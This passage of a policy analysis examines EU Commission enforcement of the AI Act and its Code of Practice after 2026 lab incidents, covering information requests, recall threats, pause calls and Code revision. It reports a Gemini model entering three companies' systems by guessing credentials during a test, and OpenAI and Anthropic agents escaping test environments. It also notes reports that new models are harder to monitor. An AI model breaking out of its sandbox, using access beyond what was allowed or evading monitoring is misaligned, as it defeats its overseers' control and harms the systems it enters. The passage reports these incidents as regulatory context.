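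Most of those requests were probably not about safety. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the figure of over 30 for the questions on copyright. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had also asked some developers of the "most advanced" models about safety and security. She did not name any recipients, but said some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

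The safety questions covered four subjects:

- how companies protect their models from theft, by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

None of these is a decision to release or withhold a model, and no public request has concerned one. The answers could still matter for such a decision later. For instance, if a company tells the Commission that it ignored an evaluator's warning, officials can ask why it found the risk acceptable.

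The Commission's tone sharpened in September. On 11 September, when asked about the OpenAI incident, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not announce any plan to use these powers.

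A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, after guessing credentials that it took to be within the test's scope (Soares, 2026, in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of both companies. Summarising the Euronews report, Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) said that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed the requests in speeches on 9 and 14 October without naming either company. The requests covered,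 among other things, whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question is the most relevant to the withholding provision, because a company that can no longer monitor a model well may have lost part of its justification for keeping it on the market.

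Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before release. The exemption does not help a company whose model was already on sale when the test took place, and it expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. A company could answer that its agent reached the real world by accident, but that would make it harder to meet its duty to show that it controls its models.

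The Code avoids part of this problem. Measure 4.2 covers a signatory's own use of its model as well as its release, so OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to run these agents only if they found the risk acceptable. They may well have found it acceptable because they assumed the test environment was sealed. Once an agent had escaped, that assumption no longer held, and under the measure each company would have needed to find the risk acceptable again before continuing similar tests. The Commission has not said publicly whether it asked for a new finding.

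According to Uuk's summary of their open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with every further step the Act allows, up to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what providers report, because the most demanding obligations depend on the companies' own declarations. Hungary proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, according to Martino Lena.

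### Calls for a pause

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a "pause" so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Each of their companies has signed the safety chapter and so has promised to stop if it cannot find a model's risks acceptable. Their support for a coordinated pause suggests that they either considered their current models' risks acceptable or did not see the Code as a reason to stop on their own.

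Hamish Hobbs, director of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Soares that "even staff at AI labs feel powerless to control the pace of change". Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which employees can use to report such concerns. Their reports could matter most for models that a company does not release, since the AI Office receives no Model Report on them.

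### Guidance and revision

The AI Office could make Commitment 4 more precise by explaining what counts as an acceptable risk, but it appears not to have done so by early December 2026. The study that the European Commission published in October covers how to allocate responsibility inside a company and includes a detailed checklist for doing so. A similar checklist for acceptance criteria would be more useful for deciding when to withhold a model.

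Other work has dealt with the evidence behind the decision. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from the European Commission's AI Office, reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside assessors. The office's *Call for participants* sought experts on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Virkkunen announced in July that the EU would expand its own capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, and aimed to have this in operation by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently. It would be a natural place to compare companies' acceptance criteria, though those companies would be taking part in the discussion.

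If the Commission follows the two-year interval the Chairs suggested, the first review of the Code will fall around July 2027. Martino Lena wants the next version to include a public list, maintained by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life cycle at which a company must make a judgement that testing alone cannot settle. Companies would state what they chose at each point and why. This would restore some of the comparability lost when later drafts dropped the common scale of the December 2024 draft, though it would not tell companies where to set their limits.

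Google DeepMind and Anthropic are pressing for industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Common standards could make it easier for a company to stop, since it would have less reason to fear that competitors would carry on. They could also set the acceptable level of risk at whatever the leading companies already tolerate, and the Code's definition of best practice would then make that level harder for the AI Office to challenge.
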